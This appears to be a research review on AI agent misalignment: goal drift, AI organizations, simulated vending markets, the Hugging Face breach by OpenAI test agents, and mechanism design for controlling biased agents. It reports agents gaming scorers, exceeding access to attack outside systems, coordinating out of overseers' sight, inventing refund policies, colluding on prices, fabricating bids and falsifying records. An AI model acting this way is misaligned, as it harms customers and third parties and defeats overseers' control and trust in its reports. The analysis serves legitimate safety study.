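An agent also has to adopt a new goal when its principal changes the old one. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make reducing emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, though Sonnet usually did when it used reasoning.

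This failure is the opposite of giving in to pressure, but both may happen because the agent's past behaviour outweighs its current instructions. An insurer that changed its priorities after a flood would have this problem if its agent kept acting as it had before. Testing only whether an agent resists change would miss this failure.

Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room. They instructed the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but put it under pressure to treat the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so one who waited five steps had a 67% chance of dying. Most of the newer models still ranked patients by insurance. They also recovered from GPT-4o mini's record better than in the trading simulation, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

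This counts as success on the drift score. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, these agents were directly aligned with the hospital, but most people would call the ranking socially misaligned. An agent that moved towards treating the sickest patients first would triage patients better but get a worse drift score. Low drift is therefore desirable only if the assigned goal is acceptable.

### An experiment on working conditions

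The trading agents read messages that argued for another goal. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Alex Imas, Andrew Hall and Jeremy Nguyen (2026) tested whether work alone could change an agent's attitudes, without such messages. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each session, the model was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict criteria.

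The researchers varied four conditions:

- **Work:** a manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- **Pay:** credits were equal, or they depended on performance, a coin flip or a rule that favoured a human-operated system.
- **Manager:** the manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** half the agents learned that low performers might be shut down and replaced.

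The agents then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with political statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI.

Repeated rejection made all three models more likely to question the system's legitimacy. Agreement that society needs "radical restructuring" increased the most. Pay and treatment made no big difference.

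Attitudes shifted by about 2–5% of the scale, or 0.12 to 0.30 points if the scale is six points long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest standardised effect, with the two averages 0.6 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of −0.6). If answers were normally distributed, a random session after repeated rejection would rate legitimacy lower than a random session after light work about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect looks large partly because Sonnet's answers varied so little. Even if its shift was as large as 0.30 points, the standard deviation would be only half a point.

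After the repeated rejections, Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution, unions and fair treatment of AI models, and more criticism of inequality. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not show these further changes. Sonnet started as the least progressive of the three on these questions, so it may have had more room to move.

Overwork is a doubtful explanation because the agents that faced repeated rejection did more work but also had longer contexts and a manager who gave no reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers could have some agents revise their work five times with clear feedback each time, and have others summarise five documents that the manager accepts without revisions.

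The study appeared on Substack without peer review. According to Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026), Imas defended this by saying that findings about AI models are out of date by the time a journal publishes them. The point about speed is fair, but it makes independent replication more important, especially with newer models. Every model in this study and in Menon and colleagues' tests came out in 2025 or earlier.

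### Notes for later agents

In a follow-up, Imas and colleagues asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. The researchers then gave the notes to new agents, all of which did the light version of the work. On average, agents that read notes from the repeated-rejection condition expressed more critical attitudes, although their own work was never rejected.

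In one note, Gemini 3 Pro warned the next worker about arbitrary rules and told it to look for ways to appeal or, if there were none, to "simply execute the task as given". Criticism in such a note therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a plan to do the job badly.

Whether such effects grow depends on how much of the shift each note passes on. If every job shifts an agent's attitude by 0.2 points and its note passes on half of the total shift so far, the total approaches 0.4 points over many sessions. If each note passes on 90%, the total approaches 2 points. The follow-up tested only one handover, so it can't show which of these patterns would occur, or whether operators' edits to the notes would interrupt the buildup.

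### Changed preferences or a role

The study's subtitle refers to "preference drift", but a commenter on Imas's site disputes this description. The commenter argues that human class consciousness depends on material interests, a body and economic dependence, none of which the models have. On this view, the model recognises a familiar story about a frustrated worker and a bad manager, and continues it. Imas and colleagues largely accept that the agents are "roleplaying" in a sense, but reply that the role could still matter if the agent were deciding an insurance claim or choosing job applicants.

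Neither the survey nor the follow-up settles this. The agent answers the survey with the rejections still in its context, and the notes in the follow-up describe the same working conditions, so they could suggest the same role.

A better test would keep the record of the work but change the agent's role. After the rejections, researchers could tell the agent that the job is over, make it an auditor for the same company, and have it decide cases in which leniency costs the company money. If the agent's preferences had changed, the change should affect these decisions too, but if it had only been playing the role of a worker, its decisions should not be affected. Researchers could also show the record to a fresh agent and describe it as someone else's work. If that agent's attitudes shifted just as much, the shift would not be caused by having done the work.

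Even a shift that passed this test would last only as long as the record or notes remained in use. It would still count as a change in utility, because such a change doesn't require a lasting inner conviction. Its practical importance depends on how many different situations it affects.

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*. They gave copies of the small model Llama-3.1-8B the characteristics of 3,309 respondents to a US social survey. A second copy then tried to make each agent's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation. The agents' commitment rose for the belief under discussion and for a related one, while their answers about an unimportant belief stayed comparatively low and stable. If the agents had merely become more agreeable or started giving higher numbers, their answers on every topic should have risen.

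This result makes a general drift in the numbers less likely, but it doesn't rule out role-playing. A model playing someone who cares more about time outdoors should also make that person care more about fresh air. Some of the related beliefs were close to paraphrases, such as one about satisfying jobs and one about meaningful work. The comparison would be stronger if the unrelated belief had been important to the agent, instead of a trivial one such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches.

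### Whether the work gets worse

Imas and colleagues do not report whether agents that express these attitudes do worse work, which is what an employer would mainly want to know. They suggest that such agents might shirk or sabotage tasks and say they plan to study this, but their results show only a change in what the agents wrote about politics.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on tasks that economists use to measure people's effort. Neither promising the models money for good performance nor telling them to behave like a human participant had a detectable effect on their accuracy. A model may therefore adopt a role without changing the quality of its work, at least on short tasks with correct answers. The study didn't test the effect of rejecting good work.

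*Workerville* (2026) uses theories of organisational behaviour to study AI agents, comparing their conduct with what psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour, such as withholding effort or harming the employer. Replacing supportive supervision with adverse supervision raised its three outcome measures by 46.8, 45.9 and 34.7 percentage points, and the direction was the same in all six models. These effects are much larger than the small effect of a curt manager in Imas and colleagues' survey. The two findings are compatible, because the studies treated agents differently and measured different things, but together they suggest that measuring political attitudes is a poor substitute for measuring conduct.

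*Workerville* also casts some doubt on the idea that agents simply act like mistreated people. When agents had an adverse memory, adding a supportive supervisor and protective peers worsened all three outcomes by 7.7 to 16.2 points. An agent playing an aggrieved employee would be expected to behave better once others treated it well. *Workerville* concludes that the human mechanisms can't explain this result, so an employer shouldn't assume that management practices that work for people will work the same way on agents.

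### From short simulations to months of work

The longest trading runs covered more than 18 simulated years, but the agents processed only about 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues note that agents were already doing tasks that required millions of tokens. A simulated quarter doesn't reproduce the unusual cases, software updates and staff changes of three real months.

Short tests are good at showing that a type of failure can happen and at isolating its cause. Menon and colleagues, for example, could give every model the same misleading record, which would rarely be possible in a real office. The tests are much weaker evidence that failures will be rare over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, but by the same 95% standard, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% per run. At that rate, an agent would have a 71% chance of failing at least once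 in 100 similar episodes if the episodes were independent. They might not be, since one failure stays in the record and can make the next more likely.

The simulations may also overstate the danger, because real agents seldom face such persistent pressure towards one opposing goal and their managers may notice and correct mistakes. Some agents in both the trading and working-conditions studies wrote that they were being tested, which could have made them behave better or worse than usual.

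An employer can study drift in its own agents more directly. It can give a case that the working agent has just decided to a fresh copy that has the standing instructions but none of the accumulated record or notes. It should repeat both decisions several times, because a model's answers vary by chance. A consistent difference shows that the context has changed the agent's behaviour, but someone still has to judge whether the agent has drifted or learned something useful about the cases.

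## Experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents

An employer who finds no drift in a single agent still doesn't know how several such agents will behave together. In the delegation games studied by Sourbut and colleagues, agents that were loyal to different principals could produce bad outcomes for everyone. Groups of agents can also go wrong when they run on the same model, serve the same client and share a goal.

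### One model, alone and in an organization

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with AI organizations, in which several agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. The researchers used the same model in both arrangements, so differences in training can't explain the results. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested.

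The experiment used 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer tends to harm somebody. In ten of them, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan. Each of the ten is based on a case brought by a different US federal agency. These cases include the Wells Fargo sales scandal and the lending discrimination for which Countrywide Financial paid $335 million. In the AI organization, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing, so any difference between the two setups was less likely to come from role-playing alone.

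The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more readers. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Every solution received a business score and an ethics score. For the software, the ethics score depended on the share of misinformation recommended or sepsis cases missed. For the consultancy, a language model graded each proposal from 1 to 7, using a consulting competition's criteria for business and Claude's published constitution for ethics. This ethics score measures whether the model kept to its developer's stated standard, which is a narrower question than whether the plan was right.

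With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In one scenario, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. Its most profitable borrowers included lower-income households and some minority communities, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organization proposed targeting postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 with products that would prolong their loans. That plan scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some of the organization's agents had raised ethical concerns, and it responded by adding a scheme to document the bank's reasons in case regulators objected.

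The business score does not subtract the cost of getting caught. A bank that followed this plan and then paid a settlement like Countrywide's might have done better with the refusal.

### What the gap in ethics scores measures

Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, nearly half the scale's range.

Single agents also refused more often, and each refusal earned a perfect ethics score of 7. This could raise their average even if their proposals were no better. Shen and colleagues therefore removed all the refusals and compared the remaining proposals. A gap of 2.27 points remained, so refusals accounted for only about 22% of the original gap.

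A refusal protects the people a plan would have hurt, so 2.92 is the better measure of the difference to them. The figure of 2.27 is better for judging whether organizations write worse plans when they don't refuse.

A language model might also reward cautious wording, so the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals in a blinded test. They told the raters to judge what each proposal would do if carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The model's corresponding averages were 0.42 and 0.85.

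Human raters also scored the single-agent proposals higher, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than with the model. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen single-agent proposal would outscore a randomly chosen organization proposal about 73% of the time with human raters and about 89% of the time with the model. The human raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics. The researchers chose the 74 proposals to cover the full range of the model's scores, so the averages don't describe typical proposals.

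### How dividing the work loses constraints

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and identified two causes. The first is that a manager agent splits the task into parts, and each of the other agents considers only its own part. Constraints that the manager doesn't write into a part tend to be lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or made financial projections did their work without raising any. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a rule against unverified sources, whereas 37 of the 50 organizations relied on a language model alone.

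The claims office could lose a constraint in the same way. Suppose it tells an AI organization to cut the cost of small claims without driving away people with valid ones. The manager agent has one agent calculate how much each request for documents saves, another write the requests and a third schedule them. All three do their jobs well, but claimants give up. None of the three instructions includes the condition about valid claims, which applies to the whole process. Like the employee who couldn't open the surveyor's report, these agents may lack information rather than the right goal.

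The second cause is that agents who object have little effect. In the consultancy, other agents ignored emails from the objectors and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mainly from those who were willing to help. In the software team, agents deferred to each other. One agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict between the two.

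Whether extra agents make an organization safer depends on how many of them must object to stop a harmful plan. Suppose each of five agents has a 30% chance of objecting to such a plan. If one objection is enough, the organization blocks 83% of harmful plans, compared with 30% if it had only one agent. If all five must object, it blocks only 0.2%. The five-agent figures hold only if the agents object independently, which copies of one model may not do.

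The transcripts are good evidence that both failures happened, but not of how much of the gap each one caused. Researchers could measure that by copying every constraint into every subtask, or by letting one objection stop a proposal, and seeing how much the gap shrank. Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps failed to close it. They also sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different lines of communication, and found that structure made little difference.

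### Where the gap closed or never appeared

The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the average score of organizations minus the average score of single agents, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
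| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

The ethics gap between single agents and organizations nearly closed in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. Most of the change in the consultancy came from the organizations, whose ethics scores rose by about 0.50 while their business scores fell by about 0.58. Much of their earlier business advantage therefore probably came from plans that the newer model avoided writing. On the news task, single agents and organizations both recommended less misinformation than before, but improved by the same amount, so the gap remained.

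Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap in ethics scores between single agents and organizations, but OpenAI's models generally did not. GPT-4.1 scored low in both arrangements, so its score had less room to fall. Organizations of GPT-5 mini were often less effective than a single agent because they failed to send emails in the right format. The researchers also regraded these models using principles that OpenAI had published, because Claude's constitution is an odd standard for another company's models. Under OpenAI's principles, single agents did better in only some scenarios, such as the bank's, where they led by 1.4 points.

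These results support the cautious claim in the paper's title that AI organizations *can* be less aligned. All five models came out in 2025, and the researchers chose tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. Organizations doing work without that conflict, such as sorting invoices, may not show the same gap in alignment.

### Simulated vending businesses

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied agents that ran their own businesses, sometimes in competition, whereas the agents in Shen and colleagues' organizations were meant to cooperate. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that they had 20 commercially available models each run a simulated vending machine for a year and told them to maximise profit. They worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business settings. Their paper is still under peer review.

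Each agent began with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and handle complaints. Some agents had the market to themselves, while others shared it with three rivals they could email. The researchers neither told the agents to break rules nor told them not to.

Agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation or by inventing company policies. Some colluded with rivals, and three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices.

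The agents paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text they processed, so thinking cost them money. In their reasoning logs, the agents went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without reading them properly. This resembles the claims employee who checks fewer suggestions as her target rises. But if refusing a refund cost nothing, an agent that only maximized profit would have refused every request from the start, even if thinking were free. The earlier deliberation suggests that the agents gave some weight to their customers or to future sales, and that the fee outweighed it. Confirming this would require a comparison with agents that can think for free.

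*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents in the same kind of shared market. The agents ran on 13 models over 20 simulated years. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to coordinate against customers, such as by fixing prices. By this definition, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulated years, but only 59 of the 79 businesses sent any.

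That last figure suggests that misconduct was concentrated in some of the businesses. The average business sent about 33 emails. If each email had the same 12.6% chance of being misaligned, nearly 99% of businesses that sent 33 emails would have sent at least one misaligned email. The actual share was 75%, though some businesses may have sent too few emails for any misconduct to appear.

The 12.6% is also uncertain because a language model did most of the classification. In a test on 50 emails, the first stage of classification found four of the seven that a researcher had labelled misaligned, and wrongly flagged one of the other 43. A later stage checked factual claims against the simulation's records and caught some of what the first had missed. Models from two other companies produced similar overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%.

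Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate, but Li and colleagues found less evidence of intent. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, such as saying a payment had been made when it had not. Reasoning logs were available for 218 misaligned emails, and intent to mislead or collude was confirmed in only 33 of them. Using the main classifier, intent was confirmed in none of the 131 cases of false claims. Both accounts may be right, because the confirmed cases were concentrated in collusion, which Soltes gave as an example. The logs were also only summaries of the agents' reasoning, and some emails that looked innocent had logs showing knowing deception.

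Error alone doesn't fully explain the false claims either. Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. The evidence doesn't show whether they misread the records or lied about them.

An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. If its usual chance was 12.6%, this would raise it to about 19%. Low stock was associated with a similar increase, although that result weakened when other models classified the emails. Li and colleagues didn't manipulate either condition, so they can't say whether either caused the increase in misaligned emails. The association with rivals' emails fits the threshold model of norms.

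The odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 days during the year. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite, because long tasks tend to make agents less coherent. They suggest that agents may have tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine. Misalignment therefore doesn't always grow over time, even among agents that compete and copy each other.

More capable models did not behave better. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's profit when working alone and its rate of misaligned emails. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, fabricated supplier bids in a competitive version of the simulation, which it finished with a record average balance of $11,182.

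### Disloyal agents or a poor instruction

Whether the vending agents were misaligned with their owner depends on what she wanted, as it did for the developer whose recommendation model increased polarisation. If she wanted profit by any means, the agents that fixed prices were directly aligned with her but socially misaligned. If she assumed they would obey the law and treat customers honestly, they were misaligned with her too.

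The instruction was incomplete. Employers seldom have to tell an experienced manager that maximising profit doesn't allow price-fixing, because the manager will usually understand that already. The vending agents may not have known that the same limits applied in a simulation, or they may have known and disregarded them.

Changing the instruction helps to separate these explanations. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports results for price-setting agents given two different instructions. Agents told only to maximise profit charged an average of $1.55 and had a profit gain of 0.202. Such studies usually measure this gain on a scale where 0 is the profit of competing firms and 1 is a monopoly's. Agents also told to avoid collusion charged an average of $1.47 and had a profit gain of 0.000. The original instruction seems to have been the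 main problem here, since adding one sentence removed the extra profit.

A clearer instruction won't always be enough, as Köbis and colleagues found with some of their reminders about honesty. And few owners would think to forbid an agent from inventing a refund policy.

An agent can cause harm by serving its company faithfully. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where an agent tasked with maximising a company's profit could suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. In most instances, the agents suppressed it. The victims might have been no better off if the agents had better understood what the company's managers wanted.

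Even an owner who cares only about money may not want this behaviour. In a real market, a cartel risks prosecution, and a customer who can't get a refund may not come back. An agent that took these risks into account might behave well under the same instruction. The owner of the vending business could therefore complain both that the agent ignored her values and that it overlooked these risks to her profit.

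### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' conduct and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

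OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, to decide what safeguards they needed. It gave the agents tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and each was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. A person could report that such a task was broken, but the agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them instead.

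About 1,200 agents met on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Most agents already had an answer the scorer would have accepted, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

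The agents were pursuing the test's score instead of its purpose, as Wells Fargo's employees did with the funding rate. They also misunderstood the score, so their actions served neither OpenAI's goal nor their own. What happened required both the conflict of goals and the mistake about the score.

The agents coordinated extensively but unevenly. One agent organised much of the work, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to it. Agents took charge of particular jobs, asked each other to wait and invited vetoes, although one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Another abandoned an experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others.

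Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

As in Shen and colleagues' consultancy, these objections didn't stop the rest of the group. But the consultancy's specialists often didn't consider the ethical constraint at all, while some agents in the incident stated it and carried on. Repeating the constraint in every subtask might have helped the specialists, but it would probably have done less for an agent that already knew the limit and accepted another agent's permission to cross it.

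Division of labour also affected the people at OpenAI. In late May, one team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance, so the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

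### What remains uncertain about the incident

It is still unclear what caused the behaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI believes the communication began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks. This explanation is plausible, but METR didn't investigate it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

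METR's investigation was narrow. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied events between 7 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the limits of this work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any important removals are noted in the report.

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on analyst agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught the analysts making errors and judging the agents they studied too charitably, and it can't rule out that the analysts lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small entries that the original agents had falsified. The broad facts of the attack don't depend on any single transcript, but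 METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain.

### Frequency, cause and cost

Researchers can measure how often something happens in a simulation because they know how many times they ran it. The rate applies only to the conditions they chose, and it depends on what they count. In the vending markets, the same misconduct can be reported as 12.6% of emails, 75% of businesses or 100% of simulated years.

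OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. Of those, 700 (about 58%) joined the attack. Neither percentage predicts what would happen in another test, because the agents influenced each other and their decisions to join were far from independent.

Simulations are usually better than incidents for finding causes, though they don't always isolate them. Shen and colleagues kept the model the same, but moving from one agent to an organization changed the roles, the messages and the amount of text at the same time. The incident combined impossible tasks, weak safeguards, a persistent model and a shared means of communication.

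OpenAI later tested one of these conditions and found that adding the instructions and controls of its public product could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is good evidence that the weaker safeguards mattered, but OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew which failure to look for. Hindsight also weakens its claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

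The incident is much better evidence of harm than the experiments are. A point on an ethics scale has no fixed relation to harm, and a simulated customer who is refused a refund loses nothing. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered compromised servers and the loss of some private data. OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security and safety work, which it describes as a significant cost without giving a figure.

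Researchers could recreate the incident's main conditions in a properly isolated simulation, then replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones in some runs and prevent the agents from communicating in others. If the attacks stopped when every task had a solution, the impossible tasks would be a likely cause. If agents working alone still tried to attack outside systems, the group would have made the problem worse but not caused it.

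## Keeping goals aligned by changing rewards and objectives

People and AI agents often pursue a score instead of the purpose behind it because they do better that way, or expect to. A principal who controls scores, pay or permissions can change them, as employers do when they revise a bonus scheme. Several researchers have proposed ways to do this for groups that include AI systems. Proofs and computer experiments support these proposals, but there is no field data from organisations that have adopted them.

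### Rules that make self-interest serve the group

Rules are incentive-compatible when each party does best for itself by acting as the rules' designer intends. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* that such rules could keep AI systems aligned with the people around them, because a designer can change the rules without changing what anyone wants.

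In one example, two AI agents each want as much of a cake as possible, while their user wants it divided equally. If one agent both cuts and chooses, it takes the whole cake. The user therefore adds a rule that whoever cuts must choose second. The other agent will take the larger piece, so the cutter gets the most cake by cutting it in half.

The rule works equally well between a person and a machine. Suppose the claims office scores both its employee and its software on closed cases, and wants them to share 30 easy claims equally. The employee divides the day's queue into two piles and the software picks one. If she puts 20 easy claims in one pile, the software takes that pile and she gets only 10, so she does best by putting 15 in each.

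The rule can fail if the software's goal changes. Suppose an update makes the software prefer files that are already digital, however hard the claims are. If the employee notices, she can put 25 of the easy claims in one pile and most of the digital files in the other. The software picks the pile with more digital files, and she keeps the 25 easy claims. Both have followed the rule, but the division is no longer equal.

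Zhang and colleagues suggest searching automatically for new rules to suit each situation, but do not test this. The support for the cake rule is a short argument about two agents with known goals. A designer who wants to replace the rule must first find out what the participants now want.

Some rules need less of this knowledge. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the employee and the software bid points from their budgets for an hour of a surveyor's time, and the hour is worth 60 points to the employee. Bidding 80 instead of 60 changes the result only when the software bids between 60 and 80, and then she pays more than the hour is worth to her. If she bids 40 instead, the result changes only when the software bids between 40 and 60, and she loses an hour she could have bought for less than 60. Her best bid is therefore 60, whatever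 the software bids.

The auction adapts when her priorities change, because she bids differently. But it follows the bidders' priorities, so it would not correct an employee who had stopped caring about difficult claims. It also depends on each bidder having a reason to save points. Software designed only to settle its own claims accurately would bid its whole budget every time.

### Mediators who change which agents people deploy

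In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that mediators, such as platforms or regulators, change the options, payments or information available when companies choose the AI agents that will act for them.

In the first example, two companies use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which makes bargaining more efficient but shifts bargaining power towards that company. The table gives the first company's payoff, then the second's.

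| | First: strong | First: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Second: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Second: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Second: strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Second: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first company does better with the cheap model whatever the second does, and the second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. So each earns 3.90, although both would earn more if they used strong models without the tool.

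A platform that banned the tool would remove the last two rows. Both companies would then choose cheap models, and their total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The second company's payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85, which would give it a reason to oppose or evade the ban. Since the first company would gain 0.72, it could pay the second 0.10 and leave both better off.

A mediator can also change behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. In another example, two companies must choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. The first company prefers ordinary language and the second the structured format, but both lose if their choices don't match. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to either company if it chooses ordinary language when the other does not.

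| First company's format, second company's format | Payoffs before | Payoffs with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Language, language | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Language, structured | −2, −2 | 6, −2 |
| Structured, language | −2, −2 | −2, 6 |
| Structured, structured | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |

Before the promise, each company's best choice depended on the other's. With the promise, ordinary language is best for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and neither collects the bonus. If the mediator also cares about fairness, it can instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Each company does best by following the recommendation, and each has an expected payoff of 4.

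The promise could do harm if the companies' circumstances changed. Suppose ordinary language becomes so expensive for the second company that its payoff when both use it falls from 3 to −3. The second company would then choose the structured format. The first would still choose ordinary language to collect the bonus, so the mediator would pay 8 for every failed negotiation. Without the promise, both companies would switch to the structured format and earn a total of 8.

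These examples are calculations with invented payoffs. Madmon and Tennenholtz also build a case study from data on bargaining between language models. Its payoffs are based on observed behaviour, but it does not test a mediator in use.

### Controlling an AI whose preferences are unknown

The mediators in these examples know every payoff. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) instead studies a principal who may not know what an AI wants or what it can do. The principal's rules must make the AI both honest and obedient, since it could misrepresent itself and then ignore its instructions. The principal has one advantage, because an AI can hide an ability by failing a test but cannot pass a test that is beyond it.

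Bergemann and colleagues examine three ways in which a weaker but more trusted monitor could control a misaligned AI agent. In most of their examples, the AI knows the right action but prefers one that differs from it by a fixed amount, called its bias. Suppose an office uses an AI agent to settle claims worth between $1,000 and $2,000, with every value equally likely, and the agent wants to overpay each claimant by $250. The office sees each payment but not the true value of the claim.

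With approval, the monitor either lets the agent decide or imposes a default, such as paying everyone $1,500. The monitor only has to know which would do less harm. The default has a root-mean-square error of $289, so the monitor should approve any agent with a smaller bias than that.

With bounded delegation, the monitor limits what the agent may do. The best cap on payments is the highest possible value minus the bias, which is $1,750. The monitor must know the direction and size of the bias and the range of the claims to set the cap, and the office must be able to enforce it.

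With full reward design, the monitor attaches a reward or charge to each action. Suppose the agent's dissatisfaction is the squared difference between the payment and the one it would prefer. The monitor can charge it 500 points for every dollar it pays out:

agent's utility = −(payment − true value − 250)² − 500 × payment

The agent now does best by paying exactly the true value. Paying an extra dollar would bring it closer to its preferred payment, a gain worth about 500 points to the agent, but it would also lose 500 points. The monitor needs to see every payment exactly, and to know the agent's bias and how the agent weighs points against its own preferences, but it doesn't need to know what any claim is worth.

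The table shows the typical error under each arrangement, and what happens if the agent's bias changes while the rules stay the same.

| Rule set for a bias of $250 | Bias still $250 | Bias rises to $400 | Bias disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default payment of $1,500 | $289 | $289 | $289 |
| Approval of the agent | $250 | $400 | $0 |
| Cap of $1,750 | $204 | $287 | $72 |
| Charge of 500 points per dollar | $0 | $150 | $250 |

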